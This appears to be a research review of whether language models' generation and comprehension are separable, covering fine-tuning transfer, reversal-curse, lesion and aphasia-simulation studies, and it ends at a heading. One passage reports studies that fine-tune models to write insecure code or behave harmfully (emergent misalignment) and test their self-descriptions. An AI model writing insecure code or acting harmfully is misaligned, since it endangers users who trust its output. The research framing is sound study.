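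A double dissociation would require every model to take the same two tasks, with the same content and matched difficulty. One model or condition would then have to do better than another on the first task and worse on the second. If the tasks are badly matched, other influences, such as a tendency to say yes, affect the results.

| Evidence | Same pair of tasks | Same content | Matched difficulty | Crossover |
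|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | No | None between language models |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Yes | Same concepts, different examples | No | One, not predicted |
| Chen and colleagues, words | Yes | Yes | No | None clearly beyond the margin of error |
| Chen and colleagues, programs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sieker and Zarrieß, German stories | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
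| Lam and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No right answers | Not applicable |
| West and colleagues combined with Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | Not applicable |

The crossover with programs comes from another experiment by Chen and colleagues. Models judged whether programs met a written description and, separately, wrote tests meant to accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. F1 measured how well the judgements and the tests each separated correct from faulty programs in the same set of 2,464.

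| Model | Judging programs | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.90 | 0.59 |

On both sets of problems, the 7B model was better than the 3B model at judging and worse at writing tests. The 72B model did best at both tasks on both sets, so a trade-off along a single process can't explain the scores, although some of its leads are within the margin of error. These results come closer to a double dissociation than any combination of separate studies does, though Chen and colleagues do not present them as one.

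Differences in strictness and overall ability could still produce all three rows of the table. About 63% of the programs were correct, so a judge that approved every program would score 0.78, slightly more than the 3B model. The 7B model's tests accepted only 19% of the correct programs, compared with 33% for the 3B model's tests. If the 7B model is stricter in general, that could help its judging score and hurt its tests. The 7B model had also helped write the programs it judged.

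In the German stories, Mixtral was 14 points better than GPT-5 at listening and 22 points worse at speaking. GPT-4o was worse than Mixtral in both roles, so again a single trade-off between listening and speaking can't explain all the results. But the "speaker" only had to pick one of two words, so the task barely tested generation. Mixtral's errors may come from a preference for "a", and GPT-5's from a different standard for what is appropriate. The two models were also trained differently, as were DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 in the potemkin study.

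## Training one ability and testing the other

Unlike task contrasts, training experiments deliberately change one of the two abilities. Researchers train a model only to generate, or only to judge, and then test both. If the untrained ability improves too, the two probably share something. If it doesn't, they may be separate, or the training may have been too narrow to help with anything else. For example, a tourist who has memorised "Where is the station?" from a phrasebook may be unable to ask where the bank is, although both questions need the same ability.

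### Learning invented facts

Davidson and colleagues tracked generation and verification while models learned new facts. Outsiders rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so the researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten differently worded statements of each fact. For this fact, they tested generation by asking what cures the disease and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali does. The training included neither kind of question.

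In the first stage, every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate the answers. Verification scores could be well above chance while generation scores were still near zero. The gap closed as both scores levelled off, except in Phi-4 Mini, where it lasted throughout training. It closed sooner in larger models. The training loss, which measures prediction error, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

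The second stage trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The result was a single dissociation, in which the models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

In the third stage, the researchers changed the answers and trained the models only on the new ones. The models soon gave the new answers when asked for them, but when asked to verify an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. Nothing in the training indicated that the old answers were now wrong.

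Davidson and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat verification and generation as distinct capabilities, not two sides of one competence. Their results don't require that conclusion. For example, a model could store each answer with a certain strength, accept any answer whose strength is above 0.3, and be able to produce only those above 0.8 (these numbers are invented).

| Stage | Strength of old answer | Strength of new answer | Produces | Accepts |
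|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly learned | 0.5 | 0 | Neither | Old |
| Fully learned | 0.9 | 0 | Old | Old |
| After unrelated training | 0.5 | 0 | Neither | Old |
| After the update | 0.5 | 0.9 | New | Both |

A single memory with two thresholds therefore reproduces all three stages. Generation fails first because it requires a stronger memory, so the gap is a resource artefact. Similarly, people may be unable to recall a name that they would recognise at once.

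The verification test may also have been too easy. The false statements paired an invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. A model could pass by accepting any pair of invented names, whereas the generation test required the exact name.

That weakness can't explain the whole gap, because Davidson and colleagues found the same sequence with real facts and more plausible errors. They asked fully trained models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that recent and widely reported events appear more often in training data. The models could neither generate nor verify answers about the least covered events. They could verify but not generate answers about events with more coverage, and could do both for the most covered events. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50%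 of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Training can fail to transfer even within generation. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities. Some statements gave the name first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and others gave the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). Each kind had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then tested the largest model on new questions in both directions.

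| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

After training on statements that put the name first, the model was tested in the reverse order and gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Yet it could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so it was capable of the inference.

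GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named a parent for 79% of the 1,000 celebrities tested, but when given one of those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name him when asked for her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

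Later work suggests that the curse depends on how a model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a Llama model scored 0% on one reversal task, while GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

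The table of GPT-3's scores shows an almost perfect crossover between two sets of facts in one model. This pattern reflects the order of the words in training, so it would be a mistake to infer that the model has one system for producing names and another for producing descriptions. If training on generation failed to improve comprehension, the reason could be equally specific, and the two abilities wouldn't necessarily depend on separate systems.

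### Models that describe their own training

Training sometimes transfers from doing something to describing it. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour without being trained to. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained models to prefer risky gambles, write insecure code, or play a game in which the model must get someone to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it first. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

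Bozoukov and colleagues wanted to know how small a change to the model would produce this effect. In the smallest version of their fine-tuning, a layer that normally turns an input *x* into *Wx* instead computes

*h* = *Wx* + α(*a* · *x*)*b*

The original weights *W* stay fixed, and training adjusts only two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The product *a* · *x* is a single number, so the change always shifts the activations along the direction *b*, by an amount that depends on the input *x*. In another version, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

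| Change to the model | Risky gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger change in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One direction in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

This is strong evidence that the behaviour and its description can have a common cause, but that cause may be crude. A vector that makes "risk" more attractive as a choice may also make it a more likely answer to a question about preferences, without the model having observed anything about itself. The effect is specific to each behaviour. Vectors from the gambling and coding experiments had almost nothing in common, and using one in the other's test gave a score of at most 0.22.

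This may explain why tendencies transfer when reversed facts do not. A single change to a model can affect almost every answer it gives, including answers about itself. But to recall Uriah Hawthorne's name, the model needs a specific link from his description to his name.

Two other studies support the idea that models have some form of self-knowledge. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data known to make them behave harmfully, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than after the second. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions changed when researchers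 altered their behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, are more sceptical. They asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer under pressure, then correlated the predictions with the models' behaviour in different situations. The correlation was 0.04 when the models were given only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. When the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The models' predictions about themselves therefore seem to have come mostly from a general idea of how AI systems behave.

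These findings are compatible because Bozoukov and colleagues gave each model one strong tendency and asked about it directly, while Blandfort and Pawar asked ordinary models to predict how their behaviour would vary between situations. It would also be useful to ask the fine-tuned models the question about AI agents in general. If a model trained to gamble said that every AI agent prefers risk, its answer would not be specifically about itself.

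### Training both abilities together

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, fine-tuned models on both abilities so that their generated answers and their judgements agreed more often. Across six tasks, this increased agreement and improved the answers, the judgements or both, without labelled data. The gains in quality matter more than the agreement, because a model could become more consistent by judging all its own mistakes to be correct.

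*COGEN* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) used a game with ten abstract pictures, in which a speaker describes one picture and a listener picks it out. One model played both roles with human partners over four rounds, and Gul and Artzi retrained it after each round. When a description led to a correct choice, they used that game to train the model in both roles. The model's accuracy as a listener rose from 53% to 73%. When it was the speaker, its human partners' accuracy rose from 52% to 78%. A version without links between the roles finished about 15 points lower as a listener and 17 points lower as a speaker.

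The links also helped before any of this retraining. When the model heard a description *u*, it scored each picture *t* by combining two of its own probabilities:

score(*t*) = √(P(listener picks *t* | *u*) × P(speaker says *u* | *t*))

Combining the two probabilities raised the model's first-round accuracy as a listener from 43% to 53%. If both had ranked the pictures in the same order, combining them could not have changed the model's choice. The same weights therefore gave different answers depending on the role. But the improvement does not require two stores of knowledge, since the average of two noisy estimates is often better than either one.

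More recent projects have trained generation with help from a reader or a checker. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains speakers using estimates of where a listener looks while searching for the described object, which makes their descriptions fit the context better. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model learned to improve its solutions after feedback. Its first attempts, before any feedback, also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% correct on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on a somewhat easier set.

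These results show that the two abilities can help each other, but not whether they are separable. Even Gul and Artzi's unlinked version was trained in both roles, so no group of models learned only to speak or only to listen.

### Why fine-tuning is a poor lesion

When fine-tuning makes a model lose something, the model also gains something. In Davidson and colleagues' second stage, the models lost their invented facts while learning others. Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour from records of it, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before it.

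Fine-tuning also has widespread effects. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model, and even a change to one layer alters what all the later layers receive. Researchers who use ablation at least know which part they disabled, but the place where they fine-tune a model doesn't show where an ability is located. Bozoukov and colleagues got similar self-descriptions from a small change in one layer and a larger change in all of them.

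Training may also improve or damage a model's ability to handle a test's format. A model trained on yes-or-no questions could raise its score by learning where to write its verdict, or by becoming less inclined to say yes, without judging any better. When Davidson and colleagues first trained models on bare sentences, without the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat, the models became much worse at following instructions. They might therefore have failed a test even if they knew the answers. The researchers fixed this by presenting each sentence as a user's message.

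### The two-by-two design

A better experiment would start with identical copies of one model. Researchers would train some copies only on generation and others only on comprehension, using the same material and the same amount of training. They would then test every copy on both abilities.

| Training | Generation score | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| None | *G*₀ | *C*₀ |
| Generation only | *G*₁ | *C*₁ |
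| Comprehension only | *G*₂ | *C*₂ |

The transfer from generation to comprehension is

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*C*₂ − *C*₀)

A value of 1 means generation training helped comprehension as much as direct training did, and 0 means it didn't help at all. Transfer in the other direction is (*G*₂ − *G*₀) / (*G*₁ − *G*₀). Each ratio is unreliable if direct training produced little improvement, because its denominator is then close to zero.

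Like any study of dissociations, the experiment needs repeated runs and tests of varied difficulty. It also needs two controls of its own:

1. Another group should practise the same answer formats with random answers, to show how much of any improvement comes from the format.
2. Each ability needs a second test in a format that none of the copies practised. If generation training doesn't improve even another generation test, its failure to improve comprehension says nothing about separate abilities.

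Training would give better evidence that the two abilities are separate if each group improved broadly at the ability it practised and not at all at the other. A crossover, in which each group outperforms the other at the ability it practised, would not be enough, because people and models usually improve most at what they practise. If training transferred in only one direction, the most likely reason would be that one task includes the other.

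### The nearest attempt

Nobody seems to have run this full design. The closest experiment is in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), where Chen, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested word lists) used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving problems, and another for judging whether its own solutions were correct. The first two columns of scores are averages over six sets of problems. The other three show how accurately each model judged solutions written by another model.

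| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves generation, but learning to generate does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging.

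The second half of that conclusion depends on the model. By the formula above, the transfer from solving to judging was 0.02 in the smallest model, −0.79 in the middle one and 0.87 in the largest. Practice at solving therefore improved the 7B model's judging almost as much as practice at judging did. Three models are too few to tell whether size or chance explains these differences.

The first half is hard to measure because the main comparison leaves out how well the untrained models solved problems. A separate test of the 1.5B model gives some idea, scoring the most common of 32 answers to each problem. On one set of problems, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the copy trained to solve 54.2% and the copy trained to judge 55.2%. Training to solve added only two percentage points, so matching it was not very difficult, although voting may hide improvements in single answers.

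Judging practice may also have included solving practice. The models could write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and an obvious way to check an answer is to solve the problem again and compare the results. Rewarding correct verdicts would then also reinforce correct solving, while solving practice never required a verdict. This could explain why judging practice improved solving but not the reverse, even if the two are not separate abilities. Researchers could test this by repeating the judging practice without written reasoning and checking whether solving still improved.

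The two kinds of training also changed how the models wrote. The 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the one trained to solve. The experiment had no group that practised only the format. Judging a mathematical solution is also a narrow measure of comprehension.

The 7B copy trained to solve was better at solving and worse at judging than the other copy. This is technically a crossover, but the differences of 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points are far too small to support a double dissociation without repeated training runs.

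## Damaged models scored for symptoms of aphasia

In 2026, several teams damaged language models instead of fine-tuning them, then checked their output for symptoms of aphasia. Most of those symptoms are faults in what a person says, so researchers would also have to test the damaged models' comprehension to learn whether it is separable from generation.

### A clinical test adapted to text

Most clinical tests of aphasia use speech, pictures or objects, which do not suit a model that handles only text. Roll and colleagues used the Text Aphasia Battery, which several of them had helped to adapt from a short clinical test. It has four parts:

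- **Connected text:** answering open prompts such as "Tell me about your first job".
- **Word comprehension:** picking one of six words, for example the animal with a mane.
- **Sentence comprehension:** answering yes-or-no questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?"
- **Repetition:** copying a word or sentence exactly.

Roll and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark each answer for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words ("the", "of"), invented words, false starts and getting stuck on a phrase. Earlier work had compared Gemini's scores with those of human experts on 561 texts.

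The scorer looked for symptoms even in the answers to the comprehension questions, and the main results count those symptoms, not correct answers. A model could wrongly answer "Yes" to the question about the axe without showing any symptom. The main results therefore can't reveal a lesion that damages comprehension and spares generation, or the reverse.

### Zeroing weights in seven places

Roll and colleagues tested five models with about a billion weights each: two versions of Llama 3.2, two of OLMo 2 and one of Gemma 3. Each layer has seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them and passes on. The other three (gate, up and down) belong to the feed-forward part.

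Each lesion damaged one matrix in one layer. The researchers multiplied every weight *W*ᵢⱼ in it by the matching entry of a random mask *M*:

damaged *W*ᵢⱼ = *W*ᵢⱼ × *M*ᵢⱼ

The entry *M*ᵢⱼ is 0 with probability *s* and 1 otherwise. The severity *s* was 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and at 100% every weight in the matrix is set to 0. The remaining weights kept their original values. The 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs. Many of these were duplicates, so the main comparisons use 44,527 of them.

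Roll and colleagues damaged every layer and matrix in turn, without looking for any particular outcome. This is a strength of the design because it prevented them from selecting lesions whose effects resembled a patient's symptoms.

Attention damage produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs and feed-forward damage in 59.4%. The mixture of symptoms also differed. To measure this, the researchers paired lesions in the same model and layer at the same severity, and averaged the difference in rate for each symptom. They then combined the 21 differences into a single distance:

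distance = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*₂₁²)

The distance was 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7), about as much as the mixture changes from one level of severity to the next. When the matrices were removed entirely, it rose to 8.1 points. After feed-forward damage, models were more likely to be vague (by 2.7 points), wander off topic (1.4) or repeat stock phrases (1.1). Roll and colleagues associate attention damage with problems of fluency and word form, but false starts, which count as a fluency symptom, were one point more common after feed-forward damage.

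The difference between the two kinds of damage seems real but small. Given the symptoms from one lesion in an unfamiliar model, a program could tell attention damage from feed-forward damage only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a second model rescored a sample, it also found a difference between key and feed-forward damage, but the symptoms tended to differ in the opposite direction. The study is therefore better evidence that the two parts do different jobs than evidence of what those jobs are.

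The symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. With severe lesions, missing word endings and missing function words were most common after damage to the first layers. Unclear meaning and invented words peaked after damage in the first half of the model, while false starts and malformed words peaked after damage about 60% of the way through. Damage to layers more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that early layers may determine meaning and grammar, while later layers determine the exact wording. However, their chart scales each symptom to its own maximum, so even a rare symptom can have a high peak. Symptoms of word form, for example, appeared at an average rate of only 0.2%.

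### Symptoms that were there before the damage

To compare the models with people, Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech from people with and without aphasia. The table compares stories these people told with the models' answers to open prompts. Each figure is the average rate of the symptoms in that category.

| Category | People | Damaged models | Undamaged models |
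|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Word form | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, stock phrases, drifting off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The damaged models had far fewer problems with meaning and grammar than the people did, and far more with repetition and relevance. But the undamaged models had almost the same profile. Small models that always choose the most probable next word often get stuck repeating the same text, so most of the "symptoms" in the table have little to do with the lesions.

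These averages include mild lesions and lesions to late layers, so they understate some severe failures. When the researchers removed the gate matrix from Gemma's first layer, for example, the model wrote "the" over and over. But the failures rarely formed a recognisable syndrome. Among the 561 texts that experts had scored, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted a template for a classical type of aphasia, and none of the 255 model texts did.

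The January 2026 study *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models* has a different emphasis, with a claim of "clinically aligned aphasia phenotypes" in its full title. Roll and colleagues accept that such work shows the failures are not random, and they found resemblances when they looked for them. They measured the similarity between profiles on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Broca's aphasia was most similar to damage to the gate matrices (0.67), and Wernicke's to damage to the up matrices (0.59). Neither match was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

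The only match that did was between key damage and anomic aphasia (0.81), a usually mild condition in which people struggle to find words. But damaged models showed trouble finding words in only 0.3% of outputs, and key damage also resembled the speech of healthy people (0.70). Every type of aphasia must have a closest match among the lesions, so finding one is weak evidence that a model has the syndrome.

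Some of the January team had earlier proposed simulating aphasia in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called "experts". If an expert handled mostly one kind of work, damaging it would be more likely to cause a selective deficit than damaging a matrix that processes every token. Roll and colleagues did not test such models, so their results leave that possibility open.

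### Searching for the heads behind a type of aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) first chose a type of aphasia, then searched for attention heads whose removal would produce it. It used 11 models, the largest with 13 billion weights, and two prompts from AphasiaBank: telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

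To guide the search, they trained a classifier on 2,584 human transcripts of these tasks and 259 garbled outputs from models. It estimates the probability that a text is healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, or a "model scramble", such as an endless loop. Without the last category, the classifier might label any broken text as aphasia.

To find a lesion for Broca's aphasia, the search goes as follows:

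1. Disable one head by setting its output to zero, have the model tell the story, and record the classifier's probability of Broca's aphasia. Repeat for every head.
2. Rank the heads by this probability. Disable the top head, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Switch heads back on, singly or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 0.5. Stop when no more can be switched back on.

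The researchers ran the search for Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type, and it succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, prompt and target. Aphasia of any type was the easiest target. The search succeeded in all 22 combinations for it, compared with 17 for Wernicke's and 15 for Broca's. In one case, Llama-2-13B lost 101 of its 1,600 heads. It still generated a claim to know the story of Cinderella, but its attempt to tell the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

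The same classifier guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, so the count of 54 could partly reflect the classifier's errors. Human experts agreed with its labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers. But one answer counted as a successful case of Broca's aphasia, from a model explaining how to make a sandwich, was "You have to ask for it!" That is a complete, grammatical sentence, so the classifier seems to treat shortness itself as a sign of Broca's aphasia. It also identified only 38% of Wernicke's aphasia transcripts in a test without duplicates from its training data.

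### What the search builds in

A search over hundreds of heads can find a combination that pushes one story over the threshold, even if those heads have no general connection with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. Juola and Plunkett warned against picking extreme cases from a large set of lesions, and such a search does this more efficiently. A fair test would check whether the same type of aphasia appears in text that the search never used.

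The Broca's and Wernicke's lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts, though the answers were still damaged. The search had therefore found heads whose removal made one answer sound like Broca's aphasia, but this doesn't show that those heads are responsible for grammar.

The search also accounts for some of the other results. In 37 of the 54 lesions, every disabled head was necessary, meaning that switching any one back on lost the intended type. The researchers acknowledge that this is largely a product of the method, because step 3 removes heads from the lesion until only necessary ones remain.

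Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia overlapped heavily. For the same model and prompt, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion also belonged to the larger one. In total, the paired lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the two types of aphasia are entangled in the models.

Part of this overlap also comes from the method. Both searches begin with the same single-head lesions, and lesions that made a story more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. Many other heads had no effect when lesioned alone, and the search added those in the same order each time. Without these heads, the searches still share 383 heads, compared with an expected 156, so the order explains only some of the overlap. The simplest explanation for the rest is that some heads are needed for coherent text of any kind.

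### Comprehension after the lesions

Unlike Roll and colleagues, the October team checked whether the damaged models answered comprehension questions correctly. They used 15 short items from the Text Aphasia Battery, five each for word comprehension, sentence comprehension and repetition. The undamaged models got a median of 8.5 items right, and the damaged models got 4. In the newest models, from the Qwen3.5 family, damage lowered scores by an average of 2.1 items out of five for word comprehension, 2.8 for sentence comprehension and 4 for repetition.

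Damage that the search selected for its effect on a story therefore usually also harmed comprehension. This association is only weak evidence for a shared system.

A few lesions were more selective. The next table shows two that the search found in Llama-2-7B using the Cinderella story. Another language model judged whether the answers to five open prompts were impaired overall.

| Llama-2-7B | Heads disabled | Open answers impaired | Short items correct |
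|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| Lesion for any aphasia | 23 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 15 |
| Lesion for Broca's aphasia | 42 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 15 |

On these scores, two copies of one model form a double dissociation. The first writes acceptable answers but fails most of the short items, while the second does as well as the undamaged model on the short items but can't write an acceptable answer. Comparing copies of one model avoids a problem with the crossovers in earlier sections, which came from models that differed in training or size. The researchers don't present the pair as a double dissociation, and there are several reasons not to rely on it as one.

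The pair was picked out in hindsight from a list of 54 lesions. The tests are also very short, so even if the two damaged copies were equally good at the short items, a gap of five or more would arise by chance about one time in nine.

The word comprehension items have a more serious flaw, because the correct word always comes first in the list of options. A model that copied the list would get all five right. This may explain why some lesions appeared to improve performance. One lesion to Pythia-2.8B raised its score on the short items from 7 to 11 while impairing three of its five open answers.

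The researchers also gave the models harder questions, taken from multiple-choice exams on world history. Every lesion to a Llama-2 model cut its accuracy from about 70% to between 20% and 27%, when guessing would give 25%. The model with the Broca's lesion could therefore still answer only the easiest comprehension questions, as one would expect from a resource artefact. The two lesions also share eight heads, when about one would be expected by chance.

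This pair is still worth retesting with a few hundred comprehension questions, answer options in random order and writing tasks of varied difficulty. If the crossover appeared again, it would be better evidence than any from the task contrasts.

### Damage while reading and damage while writing

Another October experiment comes close to separating reading from writing. The original lesions disabled the chosen heads both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. The researchers then restored the heads' normal outputs during the prompt, so the damage applied only during writing. The intended type of aphasia disappeared for 53 of the 54 lesions, and the median score on the short items rose from 4 to 8.

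The apparent production disorder therefore depended on damage while the model was processing the request. A comparable patient's speech would be garbled because they had not taken in the question. The analogy is loose, because a model keeps drawing on its processing of the prompt while it writes, and that processing includes preparing the first word of the reply.

The recovery on the short items is less impressive than it seems. With the heads restored, the model computes exactly what the undamaged model does up to the end of the prompt, including the first token of the answer. If that token is "Yes" or "No", the lesion cannot change it. A story has many more tokens for the lesion to affect. For 13 of the 40 lesions where the undamaged model's answer had been normal and restoring the heads removed the aphasia, the classifier still called the new answer a scramble.

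Damage during writing thus seems to spare short answers and sometimes ruin stories, but this could be because stories are longer. The team did not report the reverse experiment, disabling the whole set of heads only during the prompt. Running both experiments with questions and answers of matched length would be a much better test of whether reading and writing depend on different heads.

### Steering towards aphasia

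The same team also tried steering vectors, which leave every head working. They had a model process transcripts from patients with, say, Broca's aphasia and from healthy speakers, and averaged its activations at a given layer for each group. The steering vector is the difference:

*v* = average for patients − average for healthy speakers

They then tried adding *v* at eight layers and eight strengths, and chose the weakest setting that made the classifier report the intended type. This worked for Broca's aphasia in all 22 combinations of model and prompt, and for Wernicke's aphasia in 12 of them.

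Unlike the lesions, steering also worked on new prompts. Two experts labelled answers to six prompts that were not used to choose the settings. The table shows how many answers at least one expert assigned to each type.

| Steered towards | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

Accepting either expert's label is lenient, but the contrast is large. The two vectors still point in similar directions (similarity of about 0.8 to 0.9), so most of what they add is common to both types.

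Steering probably transfers better because each vector summarises dozens or hundreds of transcripts, while each lesion was tailored to a single answer. Steering still builds in the resemblance to patients, because the vector comes from their speech. An actor who had studied the same recordings could imitate either condition without any loss of language.

The crossover in the table is between two styles of production, and the researchers tested the steered models only on open prompts. Nobody knows whether steering towards Wernicke's aphasia also impairs a model's comprehension, as the disorder does in people. Intact comprehension would be a single dissociation between how a model writes and what it can answer. The October team already had the short items needed for a first test of comprehension.

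The vectors also did not help to repair a lesion. Removing the matching direction from the damaged models' activations eliminated the intended type of aphasia in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction eliminated it almost as often.

### Predicting which errors a model cannot share

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (November 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues studied picture naming in LLaVA, which combines an image-recognition system with a 13-billion-weight language model. On a standard account, a person who names a picture first chooses a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA produces only text, so it has no stage for assembling sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make the same errors of meaning as patients, such as "dog" for "cat", but not their errors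 of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

They damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights instead of setting them to zero. Across 40 layers, 100 combinations of noise level and extent, and 50 random repetitions, the model made about 37 million naming attempts. They compared it with 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each type of response, they calculated a rank correlation, which is high if the same pictures tend to produce that response in both the patients and the model.

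| Response | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | Match | 0.44 |
| No response | None | 0.42 |
| Word similar in both meaning and sound | Match | 0.41 |
| Nonword similar in sound | None | 0.35 |
| Word similar in meaning | Match | 0.32 |
| Word similar in sound | No match | 0.11 |
| Nonword unrelated in sound | No match | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions held, and the two low correlations were not statistically significant. The main analysis averages over the random repetitions, so the pattern does not come from a search for lesions that would produce it. The predictions were only partly blind, because the team's earlier work had already found that the damaged model made too few errors of sound and had reported this as an anomaly.

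The theory could also have explained either result for nonwords that sound like the target. Clinicians define these errors by their sound, yet the model matched the patients. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures with weak or ambiguous meanings are the most likely to cause these errors. But if the model had not matched the patients, they could have explained this by its lack of a sound stage.

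The difference between the two kinds of error is less clear than it appears in the table. The 95% confidence intervals for the correlations overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for words similar in meaning and from −0.04 to 0.26 for words similar in sound. When the team analysed layers separately, the correlation for words similar in sound reached 0.27 at layer 19. Some of the matches may also occur simply because unusual objects, such as stethoscopes, are hard for anyone to name.

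The study tested only naming, so it can't show whether any lesion spared comprehension. Its dissociation is between two stages of human word production, and the model is a comparison case that lacks one of them. This is a good strategy because knowing that a part is missing lets researchers rule out certain results before collecting data. To apply it to generation and comprehension, they would need a model known in advance to lack one of the two, and the design of a decoder-only model doesn't guarantee that.

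## Why one ablation test of comprehension against production failed

In *Reading Without a Reader* (July 2026), Saldaña Ulloa tried to compare comprehension and production by scoring both on the same words and then damaging the models. Production here meant only writing one correct word or phrase. The models were mostly small ones from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and the largest Pythia had 1.4 billion weights. At first the two abilities seemed to go together. Saldaña Ulloa later realised that the scoring would have produced this result in almost any model, and withdrew the claims about behaviour.

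The idea for the test came from a double dissociation in people. Those with pure alexia can write but not read, and those with pure agraphia can read but not write. A model with something like pure alexia would produce the right word without comprehending it, which is roughly what critics say language models do.

### A result that could not have come out differently

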